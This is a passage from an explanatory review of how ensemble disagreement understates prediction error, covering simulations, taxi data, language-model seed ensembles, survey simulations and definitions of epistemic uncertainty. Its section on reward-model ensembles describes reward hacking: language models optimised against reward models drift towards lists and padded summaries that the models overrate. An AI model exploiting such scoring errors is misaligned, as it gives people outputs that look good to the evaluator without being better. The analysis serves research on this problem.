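| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.190 | 0.119 |
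| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.194 | 0.172 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.269 | 0.168 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.127 | 0.097 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.179 | 0.129 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.133 | 0.115 |

The deep ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference variance at 100 points and just under a third at 500. Resampling the data did not help, since the bootstrap ensemble's variance was slightly lower. At 100 points, the three approximations to a Bayesian posterior were above the reference on average, two of them by a factor of 50 or more, although Jiménez and colleagues write that the estimates of all the methods fall below it. The paper attributes such high values to a failure to learn the function from so little data.

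The missing data variance explains only part of the deep ensemble's shortfall. In the reference distribution, seed variance was larger than data variance at almost every input, so a deep ensemble should have recovered more than half of the 0.041, unless a few unusual inputs dominate the averages. Differences in training may explain the rest. The reference networks trained for 500 passes through the data, whereas the paper lists 50, 250 and 500 passes for the deep ensembles.

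The deviations are not squared, so comparing them directly with the variances is misleading. Setting 0.147 against 0.007, for example, makes the bias look about 20 times as large as the spread. Since a mean of squares is never smaller than the square of the mean, the deep ensemble's mean squared deviation was at least 0.147², or 0.022, at 100 points and at least 0.010 at 500. These lower bounds are still about three times the reported variances, so the ensemble's spread was much too small to account for its errors.

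Part of this deviation may come from the particular training samples, because an average over a few runs still contains some data variance. The reference networks, which cover 20 datasets, deviated less, by 0.084 and 0.044. The squares of these numbers are well below the reference variance, but they are only lower limits on the squared bias, because the bias was concentrated on the left and its mean square is therefore larger than the square of its mean. These averages therefore do not show whether bias or variance contributed more to the error.

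These results also do not show that bias disappears more slowly than variance. From 100 to 500 points, the deep ensemble's deviation fell by about a third, from 0.147 to 0.100. Its variance fell by more than 40%, but the square root of the variance, which has the same units as the deviation, fell by about a quarter.

The evidence for a lasting bias comes from the left of the input range, where the ensemble's average prediction missed the shape of the function, its spread was low, and its noise estimate was well above the true noise. Increasing the dataset from 50 to 500 points made the ensemble more confident there but did not correct the noise estimate. Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the network treated a systematic error as scatter because the observations lay about equally far above and below the fitted curve. The reference variance also shrank there while the average prediction remained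 far from the truth, so retraining on new datasets measures the data variance but does not reveal bias.

### Taxi trips

In the same paper, Jiménez and colleagues also tested the methods on a real task, using 14 input variables to predict how long New York taxi trips take. They split the 1.2 million training trips into 100 disjoint subsets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each. They used these 500 networks to approximate the reference distribution, which they compared with a deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips.

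The published differences imply an average reference variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 comes from the seed and 0.0033 from the data. The deep ensemble's spread averaged 0.0083, or 64% of the total and 86% of the seed variance. Omitting data variance therefore mattered much less than in the simulation. The 0.0033 may even include some leftover seed variance.

Bias is harder to assess here because the true noise in taxi trips is unknown. Jiménez and colleagues estimated it by training five networks on all 1.2 million trips and treating their average predicted variance as the truth. They found that networks trained on 1% of the trips misjudged the noise more where their estimated bias was high. But the predicted variance of the networks trained on all the trips also includes their own squared bias. If both groups of networks make the same error, their predicted variances both include it, so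 the comparison can detect only bias that a hundred times more data would remove. The deep ensemble's average predicted noise of 0.1222 differed from the assumed truth by only 0.0004, but this does not rule out a large bias shared by both groups.

### Whether flexible networks remove the bias

In *JUCAL*, which presents a method for calibrating ensembles of classifiers, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) object to the argument from misspecification because a straight line is a poor stand-in for a modern network. They accept that an ensemble drawn from too restricted a family counts approximation error as noise, but reply to Kirchhof and colleagues that the inconsistency disappears once the models are expressive enough. They rely on the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function on a bounded region as closely as desired.

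The objection is strong for approximation error. A network with a single layer of ten ReLU units can approximate x² with ten straight pieces whose ends lie on the curve. Its mean squared error is 1/300,000, compared with 1/180 for the single line. Approximation error may still matter when the target is very complex for the network's size, as it can be for language models, but it is probably negligible in many ordinary regression problems.

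However, the theorem only states that suitable weights exist. Kato, Tax and Loog (2023) note in *A View on Model Misspecification in Uncertainty Quantification* that training may not find them, and that the network may need an impractically large number of units. A large network may also overfit its sample. To prevent this, practitioners stop training early, penalize large weights or use dropout, all of which limit how strongly the network responds to the data. As Jiménez and colleagues argue, this lowers the variance and raises the bias. Regularization can therefore shrink the spread while increasing the part of the error that the spread omits.

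Their sine experiment is a counterexample to the objection. Networks with four hidden layers of 100 units can represent a sine curve very accurately, so the approximation error was almost certainly tiny. Yet the networks' predictions were far from the true curve on the left, so the bias there must be nearly all estimation bias, caused by limited data and the way the networks were trained.

Heiss and colleagues concede much of this elsewhere in their paper. They write that deep ensembles with too much regularization usually overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty, and that practitioners usually choose the weight penalty, learning rate and batch size without considering how these affect the members' disagreement. Their method multiplies the disagreement by a constant fitted on held-out data, which can correct disagreement that is too small by a similar factor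 everywhere. Where the members agree exactly, the disagreement is zero and multiplying it has no effect.

The disagreement is therefore about how much estimation bias remains in practice. That amount can't be determined from universal approximation, which applies equally to a network trained on 50 points and one trained on 50 million. More data and weaker regularization both tend to reduce estimation bias, so the objection is most convincing for large datasets that cover the inputs of interest well.

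### Outcome distributions that no member can express

Even a network that predicts the mean perfectly may get the shape of the distribution wrong. Kato and colleagues describe a regression problem with heavy-tailed noise, meaning that extreme outcomes are more common than under a normal distribution. A network that outputs a normal distribution will never match the true one, even with infinite data. Its mean and variance may both be right, but it will assign far too little probability to very large deviations. Making the network wider does not help, because its output is still a normal distribution.

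Their other thought experiment, taken from earlier work, has more serious consequences. A road forks, and a self-driving car's network predicts where to steer after being trained on examples in which drivers went left or right. If the network's output is a normal distribution, it predicts the average of the two directions, and the car drives between the two roads.

Suppose the two lanes lie 2 metres to either side of the centre, drivers choose them equally often, and positions within each lane have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. With ample data, every member predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2 metres, so the spread is zero. Under squared error, this prediction is the best possible and has zero bias, because the mean outcome is 0. Under log loss, which scores the entire predicted distribution, the reducible error is about 2.3 bits, so the choice of loss determines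 whether the analysis counts this dangerous prediction as an error.

A network that outputs a mixture of two normal distributions could represent the fork. Classifiers don't have this problem because their outputs can represent any set of class probabilities. The objection from flexible networks is therefore stronger in classification, which Heiss and colleagues study, than in regression with normally distributed outputs.

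Kato and colleagues conclude that ensemble estimates leave out misspecification because all the members come from the same model family. They find that most of the literature ignores the issue, often without stating the assumption that the model is correctly specified. Enlarging the family reduces misspecification but makes the best model in it harder to find, so variance tends to rise. They also warn that the family with the lowest total uncertainty may not have the lowest error.

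### When the spread tracks the bias

The spread could still be a useful sign of bias if the two tended to rise and fall together. *On Bias-Variance Alignment in Deep Models* (Chen, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports such a relationship in ensembles of deep classifiers. Across a variety of models and datasets, the squared bias roughly equaled the variance at each correctly classified example. To the extent that this variance comes from the seed, the spread would be about half of the members' average error on those examples, and doubling it would give a fair estimate of that error.

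The straight line has zero spread whatever its bias, so the decomposition does not require bias and spread to be related. Jiménez and colleagues found that bias in their simulation was largely uncorrelated with the methods' epistemic estimates. Their task was regression with at most 500 training points, so the alignment may be specific to classifiers or larger datasets. Even for classifiers, the approximate equality holds only for correctly classified examples, and users don't know which examples those are when they need the estimate. They therefore cannot rely on it for cases such as the letter I, which the digit classifiers confidently agreed was a 1.

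## How much of their error language models share

The digit classifiers shared an error when they agreed on the letter I, but one example does not show how much of a network's total error would recur in networks trained from other seeds. Measuring this requires several networks of the same design and an estimate of the lowest possible loss. Language models suit the task because developers have released families of them in many sizes, some with several seeds per size.

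### Visible shares in seed ensembles

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or a piece of one, given the preceding text. Its loss is its average log loss on the tokens that followed. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because the preceding text rarely determines the next token. This minimum loss, or floor, is the noise of the problem, and any loss above it is reducible.

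Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how the members' reducible loss divides into a visible part, the geometric spread, and an invisible part, the loss above the floor that remains after averaging. The test text came from web pages collected in August 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

For example, eight 405-million-parameter models from Pythia, a family of open research models, have an average loss of 0.588 nats per byte of text (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Their geometric average has a loss of 0.562, so the spread is 0.026, or 0.0297 after the correction for small ensembles. If the floor is 0.334, the reducible loss is 0.254 and the visible share is 0.0297 / 0.254, or 11.7%.

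Nobody knows the floor exactly. It cannot lie above the lowest loss that any model achieves, which on this text was 0.334, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. To estimate it, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted curves for how loss falls with model size and looked at where they level off. The best fit was 0.317, and floors down to 0.260 fitted almost as well. Their table of shares assumes 0.334, the value in this range most favourable to the ensemble, because a higher floor leaves less reducible loss to divide by. Repeating the division with the other two floors gives lower shares:

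| Model family and size | Members | Average loss | Corrected spread | Share, floor 0.334 | Share, floor 0.317 | Share, floor 0.260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million | 6 | 0.915 | 0.047 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 7.2% |
| Pythia, 405 million | 8 | 0.588 | 0.030 | 11.7% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 2 | 0.492 | 0.024 | 15.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| DataDecide C4, 7 million | 3 | 1.064 | 0.038 | 5.2% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
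| DataDecide C4, 1.3 billion | 3 | 0.510 | 0.021 | 11.8% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Delphi, 447 million | 3 | 0.665 | 0.031 | 9.3% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | 3 | 0.446 | 0.016 | 14.4% | 12.6% | 8.7% |

Even at the most favourable floor, differences between seeds account for only 5 to 15% of the reducible loss, so 85 to 95% would remain after averaging any number of members. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues left the Pythia pair with 6.9 billion parameters out of their fits because it comes from an older release with different training data.

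### Why the share can grow while the spread shrinks

In every family, larger models disagree less. Kirsch found the same in small image classifiers and described it as a collapse of epistemic uncertainty. But in the language models, the reducible loss falls faster than the spread, so the spread makes up a growing share of that loss.

The reducible loss and the spread both roughly follow power laws in the number of parameters N. For the public models, the reducible loss falls as N^−η, with η between 0.19 and 0.31, and the spread falls as N^−γ, with γ between 0.12 and 0.20. The spread's share of the reducible loss therefore grows as N^(η−γ). For Delphi, η is 0.313 and γ is 0.200. Its largest model has about 22 times as many parameters as its smallest, so the share should grow by a factor of 22^0.113, or 1.4. At the central floor of 0.317, the share grew from 8.9% to 12.6%, also a factor of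 1.4.

This growth can't continue forever, because the Delphi share would pass 100% at around 10¹⁸ parameters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore also fitted separate power laws to the visible and invisible parts, which keeps the share below 100%. Both descriptions fit the existing models about equally well. With separate laws, the projected share for a public model with a trillion parameters is 17 to 33% at the central floor and as low as 10% at the lowest floor, so most of the error would still be invisible.

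The spread may decline slowly because of difficult tokens. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by how uncertain a fixed reference model was about them, disagreement fell quickly with model size on the easy tokens and slowly on the hard ones. The amount of training data mattered less. In small byte-level models that they trained themselves, the spread changed little once training exceeded 25 bytes of text per parameter. More data usually lowers the loss, so it too should raise the visible share, as it did in the polynomial experiments of Atanasov and colleagues.

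The size of the growth depends heavily on the floor. For Delphi, the share rises from 9.3% to 14.4% at the highest floor, but only from 7.6% to 8.7% at the lowest. The fitted trend would reverse at floors below about 0.20 for Delphi and below 0.14 to 0.20 for the other public families. These floors are outside the range that fitted well, so the direction of the trend is fairly secure, though its size remains uncertain.

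A second test avoids the floor by using a stronger model's predictions in place of the true distribution. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues computed each member's divergence from those predictions for individual pieces of text. The visible share again rose overall with size in all five families they tested. The spread also helped to identify where the error was larger. For the largest Qwen pair, it explained 54% of the variation in divergence between contexts, compared with 10% for the entropy of a single model. For the small byte-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size.

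These results depend on the reference being close to the truth. The reference for the Qwen pairs was Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family as one member of each pair. Where the reference and both members of a pair make the same mistake, the divergence is zero and the mistake isn't counted. So the test can confirm that the spread tracks errors a larger model would correct, but not that it tracks errors the larger model shares.

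### What the invisible loss contains

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attribute the invisible loss mainly to limited capacity, meaning that no model of the given size can represent the true distribution. This is an interpretation, because they measure the loss that remains after averaging over seeds, which includes all the error that members trained on one dataset share: approximation error, estimation bias and data variance. They acknowledge in an appendix that the remainder also includes limits of the data and of the optimization.

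The standard formula for language-model loss suggests that the contribution of limited data is large. It has a term for the number of parameters N and one for the number of training tokens D:

loss = floor + a / N^α + b / D^β

Suppose a developer chooses N and D to minimize the loss under a fixed computing budget proportional to N × D. If α and β are equal, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assume in one of their proofs, the two terms are equal at the minimum. Half the reducible loss then comes from limited data, and a bigger model trained on the same tokens would not remove it. In the Delphi family, larger models are also trained on more tokens, from 1.2 billion to 160 billion, so the fall in invisible loss reflects more data as well as more capacity.

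Checking the models' calibration would not reveal the invisible loss either. A model that always predicted each token's overall frequency would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would miss almost everything the context reveals. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of 45 public models without access to the text, and the largest improvement was less than 0.34% of the loss.

Building a larger model does reduce the invisible loss. In most comparisons on ordinary web text, one large model had a lower loss than an ensemble of smaller models with the same total number of parameters. Extrapolation suggests that two Pythia models would beat a single model twice the size of either only if each had at least 2.9 trillion parameters. Depending on the floor, that threshold could be more than a quadrillion. On specialized text such as chess games and chemical formulas, where ensemble members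 disagreed more, many ensembles already beat the larger model.

### Changing more than the seed

If ensemble members share errors because they share a dataset and a design, varying these as well as the seed should expose more of the error. Small variations added little spread, since ensembles of DataDecide models with five different training recipes disagreed about as much as ensembles with different seeds, and one curve describes the spread of both. Pairs that combined a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of similar size, which differ in training data and procedure, had a fitted spread of 0.029 nats per byte at a billion parameters, compared with 0.021 to 0.027 for the seed ensembles. Ensembles whose members branch late from a single training run have much less spread.

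Developers can also force members to disagree, but this does not uncover shared error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded one model in each pair for predicting differently from the other. The spread grew by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the members' average loss rose by 93 to 106% of the added spread, so the loss of the averaged prediction hardly changed. The visible share went up because the members got worse, as it did in the two-weight model with larger starting weights.

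Models from different companies differ in much more than the random seed. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested six models from four families as stand-ins for survey respondents, which researchers have proposed as a way to save the cost of interviewing people. Each model answered 60 opinion questions as if it were a randomly chosen resident of one of 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared the answers with those of real respondents.

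The six models had 58% of their error variance in common, so their disagreement can reflect only the other 42%. This is more than the shares that disagreement could reflect in the seed ensembles, but the numbers are not directly comparable. The task and the measure of error differ, and the 42% includes random variation from the limited number of simulated answers.

About two thirds of the common error (65%) was also the same in every country. The models might, for instance, overstate support for a policy by the same amount everywhere. Such an error disappears when one country's estimate is subtracted from another's. Suppose that 40% of Germans and 60% of Japanese agree with a statement, and two models give these estimates:

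| | Germany | Japan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Model 1 | 62 | 79 | 17 |
| Model 2 | 58 | 81 | 23 |
| Average of the models | 60 | 80 | 20 |

For each country, the average is 20 points too high, although the models lie within 2 points of it. For the difference, the average is exactly right, and the models' distance of 3 points from it is their entire error. To see why, write the error of model s in country c as

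a + p(c) + m(s, c)

where a is common to all models and countries, p(c) is common to all models but varies by country, and m(s, c) belongs to one model. Subtracting two countries removes a and leaves the differences in p and m.

The measured errors fit this account. Given the two percentages, the six-model average should have an error roughly 15% smaller for differences than for single countries. Its mean error was 17% smaller (16.6 percentage points versus 19.9).

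Zerhoudi then tested whether disagreement predicts which estimates are wrong by more than 10 percentage points, leaving out cases where the samples were too small to tell. The score is the probability that the models disagree more on a wrong estimate than on an acceptable one, so guessing scores 0.5. Disagreement scored 0.87 for differences between countries and 0.71 for single countries. Zerhoudi attributes the gap to the term *a*, which cancels when one country's estimate is subtracted from another's.

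Cancellation cannot be the whole explanation. After subtraction, the error of the six-model average consists only of the difference in p, which all the models share, and disagreement only of m. Disagreement can therefore predict the remaining error only if p and m tend to be large for the same questions and countries.

Another experiment casts doubt on the explanation. Zerhoudi estimated a from seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The mean error there fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points, which confirms that the shared error is real and carries over between countries. Disagreement did not change, since every model received the same correction. Removing most of a should have raised the score towards 0.87 if a had made errors in single countries hard to predict, but the score went from 0.72 to 0.71.

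Rarely chosen answers may explain part of the high scores. When hardly anyone picks an option, the models may all predict a number near zero and be right, so low disagreement goes with low error. When Zerhoudi kept only the option the models chose most often for each question, the scores fell to 0.61 for differences and 0.35 for single countries. A score below 0.5 means the models tended to disagree less on wrong estimates than on acceptable ones.

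Filtering by disagreement helped modestly. Among the estimates the data could settle, removing the 20% of differences with the most disagreement reduced the proportion that were wrong from 63.7% to 54.8%. Of all the differences that remained, about a quarter had wrong estimates, a quarter had acceptable ones, and the data could not settle the other half.

### Ensembles of reward models

Shared errors are more harmful when optimization favors them. Developers train language models using a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score responses. If the reward model overrates some kind of response, training pushes the language model towards it. Researchers call this reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members overrate different kinds of response.

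Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much the members need to differ. Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model pretrained on general text and fine-tuning it on the human comparisons. Gleave and Irving had earlier obtained poor results from reward-model ensembles and suspected that this was because the members shared a pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each of them five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

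On ordinary validation data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when used to pick the best of 16 candidate responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time, on both summarization and dialogue.

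In the next test, reward models chose the best summary from a larger set of candidates, and a bigger reward model compared the winner with an unselected summary. The bigger model rated the winner higher in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that differed in their fine-tuning seed and 90% with five that differed in their pretraining seed. The bigger model was trained on the same human comparisons, so it may have shared some of the other reward models' errors. With a judge that was not trained on those comparisons, ensembles of different pretraining runs still did best on summaries, but on dialogue the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly.

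The pretraining seed changed both the starting weights and the sample of text used for training, because pretraining ended before covering the whole text collection once. These ensembles therefore included some data variance from pretraining, which the experiment cannot separate from the effect of the starting weights.

Members of even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model to maximize the reward from an ensemble, the proportion of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Training against single members had much the same effects.

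The human comparisons did not favour lists, so the reward models' preference for them came from extrapolating in the same way beyond the data, not from the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the responses into regions where all the ensemble members make similar extrapolation errors, so their disagreement does not reveal those errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how the search for high scores interacts with shared error. Suppose that reward model j misjudges a response by c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J models and the uⱼ are independent with equal variance. As with seeds, the models' disagreement reflects only the uⱼ, and averaging reduces only their contribution, so the error of the average score has variance

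v = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

Now select the response with the highest average score from K candidates. If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the expected amount by which its score overstates its quality is at most √(2v ln K). (This leaves out any error that is the same for all responses to a prompt, since it does not affect the choice.)

With Var(c) = 1, Var(u) = 4 and four models, v is 2, and the limit for 64 candidates is 4.1. With unlimited models, v falls to 1 and the limit to 2.9, but searching 4,096 candidates instead of 64 raises the limit back to 4.1. Adding models removes only the part of the error that makes them disagree, so a longer search can still exploit the error they share.

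The pretrained model is one source of this shared error. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models rate single-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Llama models favoured words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while those built on Gemma models favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models already had the same leanings before they were trained as reward models.

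Christian and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma model on identical human comparisons. The gap between them narrowed early in training but did not close with 77,000 comparisons. In tests with different amounts of data, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Disagreement among Llama models fine-tuned with different seeds would not reveal a leaning they all share. An ensemble that included both Llama and Gemma models would show that the families disagree, but not which family is closer to what people prefer.

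### Wrong answers in common

Large comparisons of language models also find many shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two wrong models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. In the first collection, comparing two models' answers would therefore reveal a problem in only 40% of the cases in which both are wrong.

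Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A similar pattern appears as ensemble members get wider. However, the comparison with random choice exaggerates how much the models have in common, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible, and even unrelated models or people would often choose the same one.

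*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the errors average zero and have equal variance, a correlation of 0.77 means that disagreement between the models reflects 23% of their squared error.

Part of this correlation may come from the outcomes rather than the models. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and two forecasters independently arrive at that number. If the event happens, both are 30 points too low, and if it doesn't, both are 70 points too high. Their errors are perfectly correlated, although neither could have made a better forecast. This effect also raises the correlation among human forecasters, so the much higher correlation among the models still suggests that they share real errors, provided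 the questions were comparable.

Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this point. Any random error in the reference adds the same amount to the variance of each model's measured error and to the covariance between those measured errors, but it doesn't change how much the models disagree. For example, if two models have independent errors with variance 1 and the reference has an independent error with variance 1, the measured errors have variance 2 and covariance 1. Their correlation is therefore 0.5, even though the models' own errors are uncorrelated.

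An incorrect answer key has a similar effect on multiple-choice tests. If the key marks the wrong option as correct, accurate models will agree on the right one, and their agreement will count as a shared mistake. As models become more accurate, these questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors. This could explain some of the link between accuracy and agreement that Kim and colleagues found.

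### When the training labels are wrong

An incorrect answer key misleads the researcher evaluating a model, but the same kind of mistake in the training data causes errors in every model that learns from it. Suppose the sales register for one district leaves out the price of the parking space that comes with each flat, so that every recorded price is 30,000 euros too low. Whatever their seed or design, networks trained on this register will predict about 270,000 euros for a flat whose true mean price is 300,000.

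Suppose the register records y + h(x) instead of the true outcome y. The mean recorded outcome is then m(x) + h(x), and a good training procedure approaches this value as the data grow. A squared error of h(x)² remains even if seed variance and data variance both shrink to zero and the model family can represent any price function. In Brown and Ali's decomposition, this error would be estimation bias because the family contains a better predictor, but neither more sales from the same register nor weaker regularization would reduce it.

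Random labelling errors have a different effect from systematic ones. Suppose annotators mistake 30% of the wolves in a photo collection for huskies at random. A well-trained classifier will give a wolf a 70% probability of being a wolf, and the ensemble's noise estimate will be 0.88 bits, so a user can see that the prediction is uncertain. If the annotators instead label every wolf in snow as a husky, the classifier will learn to classify such wolves as huskies with near certainty. The ensemble's noise estimate and spread will then both be close to zero, while the log loss measured against the true labels can be arbitrarily large.

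Held-out data from the same source contain the same mistake, so testing on them will not reveal it. In the flats example, the predictions would match new entries in the register as closely as the noise allows. The predicted price difference between two flats in the affected district would even be correct, because the missing 30,000 cancels, as the models' common error did between countries. A comparison with a flat in another district would be off by the full 30,000.

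No analysis of the predictions alone can solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab prove this for ensembles of reward models by adding any function h to the true quality of the responses and subtracting h from every model's error, which changes neither the scores nor the disagreement. The same argument applies to the flats, where predictions of 270,000 are equally consistent with a correct register and a true price of 270,000, or with a faulty register and a true price of 300,000. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the register, such as the contracts for a few of the sales.

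## What counts as reducible

More entries from a faulty register would not correct the error it causes, but a few sale contracts would. Whether such an error is epistemic depends on what "reducible" means. Researchers use at least three definitions of epistemic uncertainty, and the ensemble spread falls short of each in a different way.

### Three definitions of epistemic uncertainty

The most widely used definition is mutual information. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace its popularity to work by Gal and others in 2016 and 2017. It starts from beliefs about an unknown J, such as the weights of the right model, and measures how much learning J would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. Write p_J for the outcome distribution under a given J and p̄ for the average of these distributions over the beliefs. Then

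mutual information = H(p̄) − E[H(p_J)] = E[KL(p_J‖p̄)]

The last expression is the reducible error, in log loss, that someone with these beliefs expects from predicting p̄. The entropy formula for the spread replaces the beliefs with trained networks.

A second definition is excess risk, the reducible error of one particular predictor. It depends on the true distribution instead of anyone's beliefs, and it includes bias from every source. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) and *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) use this definition.

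The third definition counts as reducible whatever shrinks with more data. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) describes epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data".

These definitions give three different answers for a straight line drawn through two random points on the curve y = x². Averaged over inputs and training sets, the line's squared error is 1/30. With more points, the fitted line would approach the best straight line, whose error is 1/180. A Bayesian who is certain that the truth is a straight line without noise has no uncertainty left after two points, because only one line passes through both. (For squared error, the posterior variance takes the place of mutual information.)

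| | Approximation error | Estimation bias | Data variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess risk | 1/180 | 1/144 | 1/48 | 1/30 |
| What more data would remove | 0 | 1/144 | 1/48 | 1/36 |
| Posterior variance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble spread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Which bias each definition includes

The posterior variance is zero here because the Bayesian's belief is wrong. If the model family contains the truth and the prior is accurate, mutual information equals the expected reducible error of p̄, averaged over problems drawn from the prior. This includes errors that every trained network would share. Mutual information therefore covers bias from limited data to the extent that the prior allows for it, but not bias from a wrong prior or a wrong model family. *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (2022) relates the entropy-based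 measures to a Bayesian version of excess risk, with the approximation expected to become accurate with more data when the family contains the truth.

More data removes estimation bias that comes from having too little data, but not bias from a fixed penalty on the weights. Jiménez and colleagues describe the variation that comes from the training procedure as present even with infinite data. For example, if the seed determines which of two equally good stumps training finds, no amount of data makes the ensemble members agree. Under the more-data definition, their disagreement isn't epistemic, even though ensemble disagreement is used to measure epistemic uncertainty.

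Lahlou and colleagues argue that the definition should include bias because bias can be reduced. Training data as well as architecture affects what a neural network can learn in practice, so adding examples where the bias is large can bring the network's predictions closer to the truth. An algorithm that chooses examples by the variance of predictions will overlook these regions. In one example, they fitted a Gaussian process to points near the two ends of an interval, and its standard deviation in the middle was far too small. After they added five points, the standard deviation was almost zero everywhere, so a learner guided by it would have had no reason to explore the middle further.

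Defining epistemic uncertainty as excess risk doesn't make it measurable, since the true distribution is unknown. Kotelevskii and Panov show what happens when ensemble members stand in for it. One can replace the truth by each member in turn or by the members' average, and do the same for the prediction, which gives four estimates of the excess risk. For two members at 90/10 and 10/90 under log loss, they are:

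| Stand-in for the truth | Prediction | Estimated excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each member | Average | 0.53 bits |
| Average | Each member | 0.74 bits |
| Each member | Each member | 1.27 bits |
| Average | Average | 0 bits |

The top row is the usual entropy formula. All four estimates are zero when the members agree, however far they are from the truth.

Excess risk is also defined only for inputs that have a true label distribution. Kotelevskii and Panov give the example of a cat and dog classifier that receives a picture of a pigeon, for which neither class is right. They tested ensembles of 20 networks trained on CIFAR-100. The excess risk estimates were better than the noise estimates at detecting blurred CIFAR-100 images, whose labels still apply, with an area under the detection curve of 77.6% against 71.4%. They were worse at detecting photographs of house numbers, which belong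 to none of the classes, at 74.0% against 84.9%.

The more-data definition is incomplete unless it specifies which data. Bickford Smith and colleagues make it precise by defining reducible uncertainty as the present uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after infinitely many new observations. The result depends on the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data, which differs between fields. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, particle physicists often think of more data from the same experimental design, while specialists in risk assessment think of different types of data.

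Mutual information can only estimate this long-run reduction, because it relies on the model's current predictions of future data. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the estimate had large errors for small datasets, even in simple problems where they could do the Bayesian calculation exactly. In the same problems, mutual information was a more accurate estimate of what a single new observation would reveal about the parameters. This may explain why it works well for choosing the next example to label despite being a poor measure of long-run reducible uncertainty.

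### When more of the same data never helps

In an example from Young, whether error is reducible depends on where the data come from. The input X is either 0 or 1, and one fair coin toss sets a hidden bit J. Every training example has X = 0, and its label is a separate coin toss unrelated to J. The task is to predict the label at X = 1, which equals J.

Without any data, the best prediction is 50% and the uncertainty is 1 bit. A million training examples change neither, because they only add a million unrelated coin tosses. Someone who knew J would know the label for certain, so there is no noise and the whole bit is mutual information. A single observation at X = 1 reveals J and reduces the uncertainty to zero. Similarly, a sales register with no sales from a new district may provide no information about prices there, however long it grows, but one sale in the district would be informative.

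Young uses this example to prove that two common claims about epistemic uncertainty, both of which Gal helped to popularize, are incompatible. The first is that epistemic uncertainty equals mutual information, which makes the whole bit epistemic. The second is that it is the part of the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. None of the bit is epistemic by that standard, so if there are only two kinds of uncertainty, it must be noise, but the noise in this example is zero.

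Young proposes three categories instead of two:

- aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even for someone who knows J
- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the same source would remove
- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data from a different source would remove.

Uncertainty about whether the sales register omits parking spaces is mechanism-reducible.

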